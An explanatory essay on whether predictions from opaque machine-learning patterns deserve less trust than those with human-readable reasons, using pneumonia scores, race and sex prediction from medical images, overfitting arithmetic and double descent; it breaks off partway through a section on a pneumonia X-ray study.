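# Human-Explainable Reasons and Opaque Statistical Patterns in Model Predictions

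## The argument for wanting a reason behind a prediction

A predictive model takes measurements of a case and returns a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will die. Some models reach their forecasts by steps that a person can read and state as a reason, while others combine thousands or millions of measurements in ways that nobody can put into words. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the lack of a reason should count against a model whose forecasts have been accurate so far.

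CURB-65 and CAPE both estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying within thirty days, with similar accuracy according to the expert review *Ten Issues for Updating in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026) lists CURB-65 among the most widely used scores for this purpose. It gives a point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over, and a doctor can add up the points at the bedside. CAPE is a neural network (in effect a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights) that computes its score from a chest X-ray. Suppose both methods put a newly admitted patient at high risk. The doctor can explain the CURB-65 result by pointing to the patient's confusion, fast breathing and age, but CAPE provides only a number computed from many thousands of pixel values.

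### The terms, in one small example

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 past pneumonia patients. Each property it records about a patient, such as age or breathing rate, is a *feature*. If each feature has its own axis, a patient aged 72 who takes 31 breaths a minute is the point (72, 31) in a two-dimensional *feature space*. In *training*, a program adjusts a formula until its scores fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. With two features, the result is a line or curve that can be drawn on paper, with the high-risk patients on one side. If the features are instead the brightness of every pixel in a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel X-ray, each patient is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Training works in much the same way, but nobody can draw the boundary or briefly describe what lies on either side. A region or direction that predicts the outcome but that nobody can describe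 is an *opaque pattern* (informally, a "blob").

Suppose the hospital also records bed numbers, and by chance many of the patients who died had been in beds ending in 7. A flexible program will learn this pattern and give anyone in bed 17 a higher risk score. This is *overfitting*, in which the formula fits an accident of the training sample and is less accurate on new patients from the same hospital. The standard remedy is a *held-out test*, in which the hospital trains the program on 800 patients and measures its accuracy only on another 200. Among those 200, patients in beds ending in 7 are probably no more likely to die than the others.

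A different kind of accidental pattern passes that test. Suppose nurses put the sickest patients in beds 1 to 6, next to their station. A low bed number then predicts death in both the 800 and the 200, because the same nurses assigned all the beds. In a hospital with a different floor plan, the pattern is useless. A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts well in the collected data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. The difference between the patients in the records and the patients the model is later used on is called a *distribution shift*.

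The usual measure of accuracy here is the *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two of the held-out patients died, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survived, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. In five of these pairs, the patient who died has the higher score, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

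Published figures allow a similar comparison for heart disease. RSNA's *AI Predicts Heart Disease Risk Using Single X-Ray* (2022), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a network trained on 147,497 chest X-rays from 40,643 people. The standard alternative is a risk score that uses age, sex, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes, blood tests and a few other items. *New AI Algorithm Predicts 10-Year Cardiovascular Risk From Chest X-Ray*, from the news service HealthDay, reports an AUC of 0.64 for the network and 0.65 for the standard score. Both figures are modest, since each method would put a random pair of patients in the right order about two times in three. But the researchers could calculate the standard score for only 21% of their 11,430 test patients, because the other patients' records lacked an entry such as cholesterol, while the network needs only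 the X-ray. The published version of the study, *Deep Learning to Estimate Cardiovascular Risk From Chest Radiographs* (Weiss, Raghu and colleagues, 2024), reports that the network still predicted heart attacks and strokes after adjustment for the standard score. So the X-ray contains useful information that the readable list of risk factors misses, and refusing to use the network means losing that information.

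### The premises

An article from the Prindle Institute (2020), an American ethics centre, gives the intuition behind the argument. A doctor diagnoses cancer, the patient asks why, and the doctor replies, "I just know." Few patients would find that reassuring. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A person can compare a stated reason with whatever else is known about the matter.
2. Nobody can do that with an opaque pattern.
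3. A pattern that nobody can compare with other knowledge may be an accident of the data.
4. So a prediction from an opaque pattern deserves less trust than an equally accurate prediction with a reason.

People can compare reasons with their other knowledge almost by definition, since a *reason* here means a statement that a person can understand and check. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient's urea has been high for years because of kidney disease can discount that point of the CURB-65 score. Rudin (2018) gives an example from American courts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see this omission, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know of it.

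How often people catch errors this way is an empirical question, though, and a legible reason can be a bad one. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reanalyzed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, gave two features the most weight. A model with only those two was wrong for 22.9% of the patients. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been wrong for only 20.6%.

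The claim that opaque patterns cannot be compared is also partly a matter of definition, but it applies only to the pattern. People can still inspect the outputs, and a doctor can notice when a score ranks a dying man below a healthy one. Whether the pattern behind a particular score has to stay opaque is an empirical question too, and depends on how good the tools for reading it are. Opacity plainly makes criticism harder. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Brad Efron pointed out that anyone can check the efficiency of a logistic regression, whereas analysing the limits of a support vector machine (which separates cases with a boundary in a space of very many features) is "no small matter".

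Most of the weight falls on the step about accidents, and as it stands the step is too weak to bear it. Any pattern *may* be an accident, including the five points of CURB-65. To reach the conclusion, the argument needs a comparison between patterns that have passed the same held-out test:

P(fails later | passed the test, opaque) > P(fails later | passed the test, with a reason that people have checked)

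Researchers could in principle settle this claim by tracking pairs of equally accurate models in new hospitals and counting the failures. The claim covers two dangers that need different defences. A large enough held-out test protects well against a pattern like beds ending in 7, whether or not anyone can name the pattern. The test is useless against a pattern like beds near the nurses' station, but a person who could read "low bed number" in the model would object to it immediately.

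The argument is therefore strongest where conditions change. David Cox, who also commented on Breiman's paper, said he accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box may be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the old ones. He gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples. But much prediction, he said, concerns different conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. The data address that question only indirectly, and without some understanding of the underlying process, the forecast becomes more and more tentative.

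Finally, the conclusion depends on what trust means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that if trust is confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and a reason adds nothing. Trust might also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, but that is a fact about the person. The meaning that helps the argument is a third one Lipton discusses, confidence that the model will do well when the real aims and conditions of use differ from those in training.

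*machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against this view with an invented case. One protein cluster in microscope images identifies cancer cells with an AUC of 0.99 but looks harmless even to a skilled oncologist. Another looks black and ugly, as people expect cancer to look, and has an AUC of 0.989. The case is meant to show that we shouldn't give up any accuracy for a marker just because it looks right. The warning is fair, since "what else we know" can include prejudice. But the case assumes that the small advantage is real and will last. The essay's AUC comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the same data, so it doesn't show what would happen under distribution shift. A commenter replied that demanding explanations might itself guard against overfitting, and the essay's author partly agreed.

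### Three meanings of "reason"

The word has at least three senses in this debate: the cause in the world, the computation in the model, and a justification that somebody offers to a person. A single patient shows how far apart they can be. Imaging Technology News describes a 69-year-old man with pneumonia in the lower right lung. His CURB-65 score was 4 out of 5. A neural network that worked from his chest X-ray put his risk of dying within thirty days at only 9%. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, lit up over the heart and liver, away from the pneumonia. The man recovered and was alive fourteen months later. (One survivor proves little, since plenty of patients at high risk survive.)

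The question of why the risk was low has three kinds of answer. A causal answer would describe his body and his treatment, such as how far the infection had spread and how well his heart coped. A computational answer is the arithmetic that led from the pixels to 9%. A doctor might also offer his family a justification, for instance that the heart on the X-ray is of normal size and so he has strength in reserve. This would be sensible and would fit the heat map, but nobody knows whether it has anything to do with what the network computed, because the map shows where the influential pixels were, not what about them mattered.

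A readable rule can also fully explain how a prediction was computed without identifying what causes the outcome. CURB-65 adds a point for age, which completely describes that step in the computation, but turning 65 does not itself cause death. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives an example in which an explanation method picks out age as the cause of a disease when the true cause is smoking. No method could have identified smoking, because it was not among the recorded features. Lipton notes that in a simple linear model the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

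*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) formalizes this gap. Let *f* be the real process that produces the outcomes, *h* a model trained to approximate it, and *g* = *E*(*h*) an explanation of the model produced by some method *E*. Testing the model compares the outputs of *h* with the outcomes of *f*, and checking the explanation compares *g* with *h*. Neither check examines how *f* works, so even perfect results on both don't show whether *h* works the way *f* does. Evidence on that has to come from theory, from similar systems that scientists already understand, or from experiments. Oh and Jin concede that someone who wants only a prediction doesn't need this evidence, since a good record justifies belief in the model's output. But that record covers the population it was compiled on, and a distribution shift takes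 the model outside that population.

An exception is when the model's computation is also the cause of the outcome. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that when a bank lets a model decide on loans, the model itself produces the refusal. A correct account of the computation then explains why the bank refused the applicant, though not why borrowers default.

A justification for a prediction may not describe how the model made it. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model actually computed, which takes more than reproducing the model's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the internal steps agree too. Rudin points out that most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and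 make no explicit use of race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model that uses race could imitate the first fairly well. The explanation "The program flagged him because he is black" would then fit the predictions but misdescribe the program. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that people may find explanations that are true to a model's internals arbitrary and useless for the task, and prefer explanations that follow the model less closely.

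The argument therefore requires a reason that someone can state, that is faithful to the model's computation, and that concerns things about which people have independent causal knowledge. If the reason isn't faithful, a doctor who checks it against medical knowledge learns nothing about the model.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

There are two broad ways to supply a reason. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each prediction, as with CURB-65. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account that a separate method produces after training, like the heat map of the man's chest. An interpretable model's description is faithful because it is the same thing as the computation, whereas the faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation has to be demonstrated.

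The debate over which to prefer, and whether either is needed, is older than today's neural networks. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assumed a form for the process that generates the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the fitted numbers. Algorithmic modellers, the other 2%, treated the process as unknown and judged a model by its accuracy on held-out cases. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers, partly because he thought that accuracy generally requires complexity. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) disputes that claim. His other complaint was that many different equations can predict almost equally well while giving weight to different features, so a reason taken from one may not appear in another. With 30 candidate features, for example, there are about 140,000 ways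 to choose five. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and researchers now call all the nearly-best models in a class a *Rashomon set*.

By 2016 demands for interpretability were common in machine learning, but Lipton complained that hardly anyone making them had defined the word. He suggested that people ask for interpretability when a test score fails to capture what they care about in actual use. He split the proposals into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Transparency can apply to the whole model, if a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time (*simulatability*); to its parts, if each input, weight and step has a plain meaning (*decomposability*); or to the training procedure, if one can prove, for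 example, that it will settle on a unique solution (*algorithmic transparency*). He counted verbal accounts, visualisations, descriptions of what mattered near one particular case, and similar past cases, as when a doctor cites a case study, as post-hoc explanations. Humans offer only this kind, and *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021) points out that nobody can say exactly how they recognise the digit.

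A model can have a simple form without giving readers a reason they can check. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Investigating the relationship between breast cancer risk factors and an AI-generated mammographic texture feature*, for example, describes a risk score with a five-year AUC of 0.74 as a transparent weighted sum. But the sum captures the texture of whole mammograms, each made up of millions of pixels. A woman who asked why her score was high could receive every correct weight and still have no reason that she or her doctor could check.

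## How a prediction can rest on a pattern nobody can name

The mammogram score was a simple weighted sum of quantities that would mean nothing to a patient. Most neural networks for images also end in a weighted sum, and its inputs are learned in training rather than chosen by a person.

### From pixels to a prediction

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, describe a network as a sequence of mathematical operations on pixel values. Their network analyzed photographs of the retina and had 22 million adjustable weights, which started at random values. For each photograph, the training program compared the network's output with the known answer and changed the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chose which properties of the retina the network should measure.

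By the last step but one, these operations have turned the image into a list of numbers, or *vector*. In DenseNet-121, a design common in X-ray research, the vector has 1,024 numbers. Each is a feature, but because its formula came out of training, researchers call it a *learned feature*. The final step multiplies each learned feature *z* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b

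A score above zero means one class, and a score below zero means the other. The points where the score is zero form the *decision boundary*, which is flat, like a straight line on paper, but in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

A flat boundary works only if the earlier steps have arranged the cases so that it can separate them. Suppose that breathing too slowly and breathing too fast are both dangerous. No single cut-off on breathing rate separates patients at 8 and 32 breaths a minute from a healthy one at 16. But if an earlier step computes the distance from 16, the two endangered patients get values of 8 and 16 and the healthy one gets 0. A cut-off at 5 then puts the two patients with opposite problems on the same side and the healthy one on the other. Training adjusts many such quantities together, and cases that are alike for the task end up near one another, even if a person would see no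 likeness.

The vector can also contain information that the task never called for. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, removed its final step and froze all the other weights. They then trained a new final step to predict the patient's self-reported race from the same vectors, and it reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) examined the vectors of 127,118 chest X-rays along the four directions in which they varied most. In a large general-purpose network, male and female patients were clearly shifted apart along all four, while a network trained on a single collection showed no obvious separation. (How networks store concepts in such directions is a subject of its own.)

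### A thousand weak features

A model can predict well from features that are almost useless individually. For example, it might have to separate two equally common classes, A and B, using 1,000 features that vary independently of one another. On each feature, class A averages 0.1 standard deviations higher than class B. For comparison, the difference in height between men and women is nearly twenty times as large.

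If the values follow a bell curve and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2) and the best possible accuracy is Φ(*d*/2). Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For one feature, *d* is 0.1, so the AUC is about 0.53 and the best possible accuracy is 52%.

The features are all equally informative, so the best weighted sum gives them equal weights, which amounts to adding them up. The gap between the classes grows to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The random scatter grows more slowly because high values on some features cancel low values on others, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √1000, about 31.6. The separation is therefore 100/31.6 = 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.16.

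| Features used | Separation | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 94% |

No short list of features explains the result in the bottom row. Every set of ten features does equally well, hardly better than guessing, and leaving out any hundred lowers the accuracy only from 94% to 93%. A typical member of class A is above the midpoint on about 520 of the features and below it on the other 480, so an explanation of why the program put this case in class A could list a thousand tiny contributions, almost half of them counting against class A.

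The prediction is still sound, because the shifts are real by assumption and the weights are known. If the weights were estimated from a small sample, the sum would predict less well. The result also depends heavily on the features being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01 within each class, much less of the scatter would cancel and the AUC would be 0.75. Neighbouring pixels are far more closely correlated than that, so the example proves only that such patterns are possible, and real data are needed to establish whether they occur in practice.

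### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), the published version of *Reading Race*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays. Radiologists generally thought this was almost impossible. The paper treats race as a social category and notes that genes vary more within races than between them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later compared an X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found that the model encoded significantly more demographic information, including race.

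Gichoya and colleagues' networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same source. Networks trained on one of the three American collections and tested on another still reached 0.96 to 0.98. These results rule out both overfitting and a quirk of any one hospital as the explanation.

The researchers then tried to find the pattern by elimination. If the model relied on body build, for example, build alone should predict race nearly as well as the X-ray does. If it relied on bone density, hiding the bones should ruin the prediction.

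| Candidate | Test | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at best |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.95 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image | 0.96 and 0.945 (two collections) |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from these alone | 0.65 at best |

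The team also degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture. Even when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the filtered picture was an X-ray, the networks still performed well. They also predicted better than chance from images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Covering the regions that heat maps had marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The team said it was "unable to isolate specific image features" responsible for the result.

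Two of the tests are weaker than they look. The researchers could not check whether clipping the bright pixels had removed all the bone. And a network trained on data in which the diseases were equally distributed reached an AUC of only 0.75, which is some evidence against the claim that disease hardly matters.

The most informative test divided each image into a grid of nine squares. In most cases, a single square gave a prediction almost as good as the whole image did. In the thousand-feature example, a ninth of the features would give an AUC of only 0.77. Much of the information in the X-ray pattern therefore seems to be repeated across the image, rather than split into many small pieces that all have to be added together. This limits what elimination can show, because removing one of several cues that carry the same information makes little difference, even if the network was using it.

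Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) later named some of the cues in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained an image generator to produce versions of an X-ray with one attribute increased or reduced, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it. The bone result is compatible with the clipping test if bone is one of several interchangeable cues. A panel of doctors and social scientists thought the other two attributes were probably confounders, produced by other differences between the groups. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic lung disease, and the panel noted that lung volume tends to vary with behaviour and environment and has no known link to race. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at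 the bedside, so their position may reflect who gets which kind of X-ray. But Black patients are more often in hospital, so higher collarbones should then have raised the probability, and the panel could only suggest that the training data were unusual. For some attributes, the experts could see the change in the animated images but could not describe it.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier findings that the position in which an X-ray was taken contributes heavily to predictions of race, and that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, without their locations, is enough to predict race above chance. Sutariya and Petersen repeated the frozen-network test with more carefully selected data and could predict race with an AUC of only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference on held-out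 cases from the same source. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and left diagnostic accuracy almost unchanged.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words, and attributes the prediction of race largely to non-biological confounders. It compared White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had identified with more than 95% confidence. A difference between those two groups is a good clue to what the classifier relied on, but not proof. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that the signal lay mostly outside the heart, such as in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts, and that accuracy was low when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart.

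The X-ray pattern is therefore better understood than it was in 2022, but nobody has produced a list of cues that reproduces an AUC of 0.97. The partial explanations also show that stability across hospitals does not guarantee a biological cause, since American hospitals may share practices that affect the images. Banerjee and colleagues worried that if a diagnostic model used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same X-rays could not tell.

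### Sex in photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues trained their network on photographs from 284,335 patients in two collections: the UK Biobank, a research study whose participants were mostly White and not diabetic, and an American screening service whose patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. On patients held out of training from each collection, the network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. This is strong evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't test the network in an unfamiliar setting, because both collections had also supplied training photographs.

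Eye doctors knew of nothing in the retina that would allow this. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find where the information was, and showed 100 of them for each prediction to three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, so they may not describe the one that scored 0.97. They also don't show whether the size, shape, colour or tilt of the disc mattered. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) found a different pattern in diabetic patients. Its heat maps tended to highlight the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

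A group in Japan began instead with properties that people can name. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) described 1,653 healthy eyes from the island of Kumejima with 42 measurements, such as the angles of the main vessels, the roundness of the optic disc and the colour at nine places. They combined these in a regression, a weighted sum much like the last step of a network, to predict sex. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener colour around the disc. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the same team reports an accuracy of 80.4% for this method, against 97% for deep learning, and accepts that the measurements may not fully capture the difference between the sexes.

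The second of those figures is Poplin's AUC of 0.97, and the first is probably an AUC too, because *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports the matching result for young adults, 77.9%, as an AUC. If so, the formulas from the thousand-feature example give a rough estimate of how much the named measurements explain. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a separation of about 2.7, and an AUC of 0.804 to about 1.2. For independent features, the squared separations of the individual features add up, and 1.2² is about a fifth of 2.7². By this estimate, the 42 measurements contain roughly a fifth of the evidence that the network used. The fraction is only a rough guide because the two studies examined very different populations.

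People can also learn to recognise some of the patterns they had missed. Bownds (2023), in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, quotes the results of an experiment by Delavari and colleagues, who used a network to find new retinal features that differ between the sexes and then taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance, or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, 2024) presents the method as a way of finding markers of disease. The original network was as accurate in 2017, when no expert could name the pattern, as it was six years later, when part of it could be taught.

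### Whether every useful prediction has a short explanation

The essay with the two protein clusters argues that many problems worth giving to a machine have no explanation short enough to be useful. In one example, a program advises a bank to lend a customer at most $14,200, based on terabytes of records about him and the outcomes of millions of earlier loans. No single record is decisive, and small changes to several of them could change the answer. The essay compares this with particle physics, where an outsider would need years to follow a full account of why the data show a Higgs boson. It adds that some patterns stay unexplained because they are dull. A person could probably learn to read faint blotches on dental scans, but few would spend years doing so. The trained ophthalmologists are a good example of this last point.

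In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) generalizes the argument. People can absorb only so much information before an explanation stops helping them, so its useful length is limited. Models can keep growing past that limit, and the larger they are, the more an explanation has to leave out. In the thousand-feature table, for example, an explanation that mentions ten features leaves out nearly everything that made the prediction accurate.

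The protein clusters illustrate this poorly, though. In the full story, the ugly cluster and the harmless-looking one nearly always appear together in cancerous cells, and the algorithm gives them 49% and 51% of the weight. A human reviewer wants to shift weight to the ugly one. A commenter on the essay replied that a model relying on the harmless-looking cluster is already explained in the sense that matters, because anyone can point to the cluster, show that the model responds to it, and count how often it appears in cancerous cells. Some people, the commenter said, merely "find the explanation aesthetically unpleasing". The reply is correct. Nobody in the story knows why the cluster accompanies cancer, but medicine has often used markers without knowing that. A better illustration would have a thousand faint clusters, none of which anyone could pick out as a marker.

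Even then, a short explanation may exist at another level. Sarkar points out that physicists predict how fluids flow with equations that ignore the individual particles. Something similar could be true of the retina. Yamashita and colleagues report that their measurements identified the sex of children with 56.3% accuracy at the age of eight and a half and 73.1% at eleven and a half, and they suggest that sex hormones may be shaping the eye. If they are right, the cause is easy to state, since hormones alter many parts of the retina slightly, even though the computation that detects those alterations is still long. So the argument for unexplainable problems shows only that there may be no short and accurate account of how the model reached its answer, and it doesn't rule out a short account of why the answer tends to be right.

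### Opacity and overfitting

Opacity and overfitting can each occur without the other. The pattern in the thousand-feature example is as opaque as a pattern can be, but it isn't overfitted, because nothing was fitted. The rule that patients in beds whose numbers end in 7 are likely to die is pure overfitting, yet it takes one line to write down. The pattern in the retina was never overfitted, and it became less opaque when the ophthalmologists learned to see part of it.

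A pattern that isn't overfitted can still fail at a new institution, and we can't tell from its opacity alone whether it will. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well, apparently because they relied on other characteristics that happened to differ between the racial groups. All of these networks were equally hard to interpret. But cardiologists already knew that hearts change with age and differ between the sexes, and that standard heart measurements barely vary with race, so they could have identified the doubtful prediction without inspecting the networks.

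## When an opaque pattern fails, and which tests catch it

The networks that predicted race from heart ultrasounds did worse at new institutions, but opaque patterns can fail in other ways too. Besides overfitting and shortcuts, there is *underspecification*, in which many models may be equally accurate on the available data, and training may produce one that performs poorly under new conditions. A test that catches one of these failures can miss the others.

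### Overfitting in the thousand-feature example

In the thousand-feature example, the program had the right weights, but normally it has to estimate them. Suppose it has 50 training cases from each class and gives each feature a weight equal to its average in class A minus its average in class B. The true difference is 0.1 standard deviations, but the estimate has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, which is twice as large.

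To classify a new case, the program multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The average score differs between the two classes by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10. The score's scatter within a class is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A squared weight averages 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so the 1,000 squared weights sum to about 50 and the scatter is √50, or about 7.1. The separation *d* is 10/7.1 ≈ 1.41, and Φ(*d*/2) gives an accuracy of 76%. Accuracy would be 91% with 500 training cases per class, and it was 94% with the true weights.

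Now suppose the classes do not differ on any feature. The program still computes a thousand weights, but they are pure noise, and its accuracy on new cases is 50%.

The training scores look almost the same with or without a real signal. Each training case supplied one fiftieth of its class average, so the weights are shifted slightly towards its values. Over a thousand features, this adds about 1,000/50 = 20 to the score of every training case in class A and subtracts about 20 in class B. Without any signal, the gap between the classes is therefore 40 and the scatter is 6.3, a separation of about 6.4. With the real signal, the gap is 50 and the scatter is 7.0, a separation of about 7.1.

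| | Accuracy on the training cases | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real signal | 99.98% | 76% |
| No signal | 99.93% | 50% |

Either program would normally classify all 100 of its training cases correctly, but 100 new cases are enough to tell them apart. A program that guesses gets about 50 of the new cases right, with a standard deviation of 5, so 76 correct answers would be more than five standard deviations above chance.

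This test does not require an explanation of the pattern, and reading the weights would be a poor substitute for it. Even with the real signal, about 31% of the weights have the wrong sign. A person reading the weights of both programs would see two long lists of small numbers with no obvious difference between them.

### Whether large models must overfit

The program in this example has ten times as many weights as training cases. According to the classical account, as a model grows past a certain size, it fits more noise and its error on new cases rises. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes how the error often falls again beyond a second, larger size. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) locates the peak in error at the size where the model can only just fit its training data, and credits Belkin and colleagues with introducing this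 pattern, called *double descent*, in general form in 2018.

A case with nothing to learn shows how it works. A program fits a weighted sum of *p* independent features to *n* cases whose outcomes are pure noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction is always 0, so anything else the program predicts is error. With fewer features than cases, the average squared error from this source is *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1). With more features than cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. If the program takes the set with the smallest squared weights, the error is *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1). For 100 cases:

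| Features | Added error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When there are about as many features as cases, there is hardly any choice of weights, and fitting the noise takes very large ones. With a thousand features, the program can fit the same noise with tiny weights that do little damage on new cases. The formulas also show how more data can hurt. With 200 features, going from 100 cases to 190 raises the error from 1.0 to 21. (A real signal complicates the picture, because very small weights also understate the signal.)

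*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back three decades and shows it in both a linear model and a neural network. It adds that the larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, so counting their weights overstates their complexity. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions whether double descent matters much in practice. Engineers usually stop training early, which tends to remove the peak, and studies of language models of increasing size generally don't find one. On either view, large models don't necessarily overfit, and a held-out test can check whether a particular model has.

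### Test sets that researchers use again and again

A held-out test protects against overfitting only if the test cases don't influence the model. Researchers who try many models and keep the one with the best test score are using the test set as training data. With 200 test cases, the best of 1,000 programs that guess between two answers would score about 61%. With 10,000 test cases, it would score less than 52%, so picking the best score inflates results much less when the test set is large.

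Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had been reusing for about a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Improvements on the old test sets grew on the new ones, whereas they should have shrunk if reuse had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one set of cases but were ranked on a second set, used only once.

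So reuse is a serious danger for small test sets but apparently a minor one for large public benchmarks. The drop on ImageNet is still worrying, because even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of images again shifted the distribution enough to lower accuracy by more than ten points.

### A pneumonia network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana for an outside test. The three sources supplied 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

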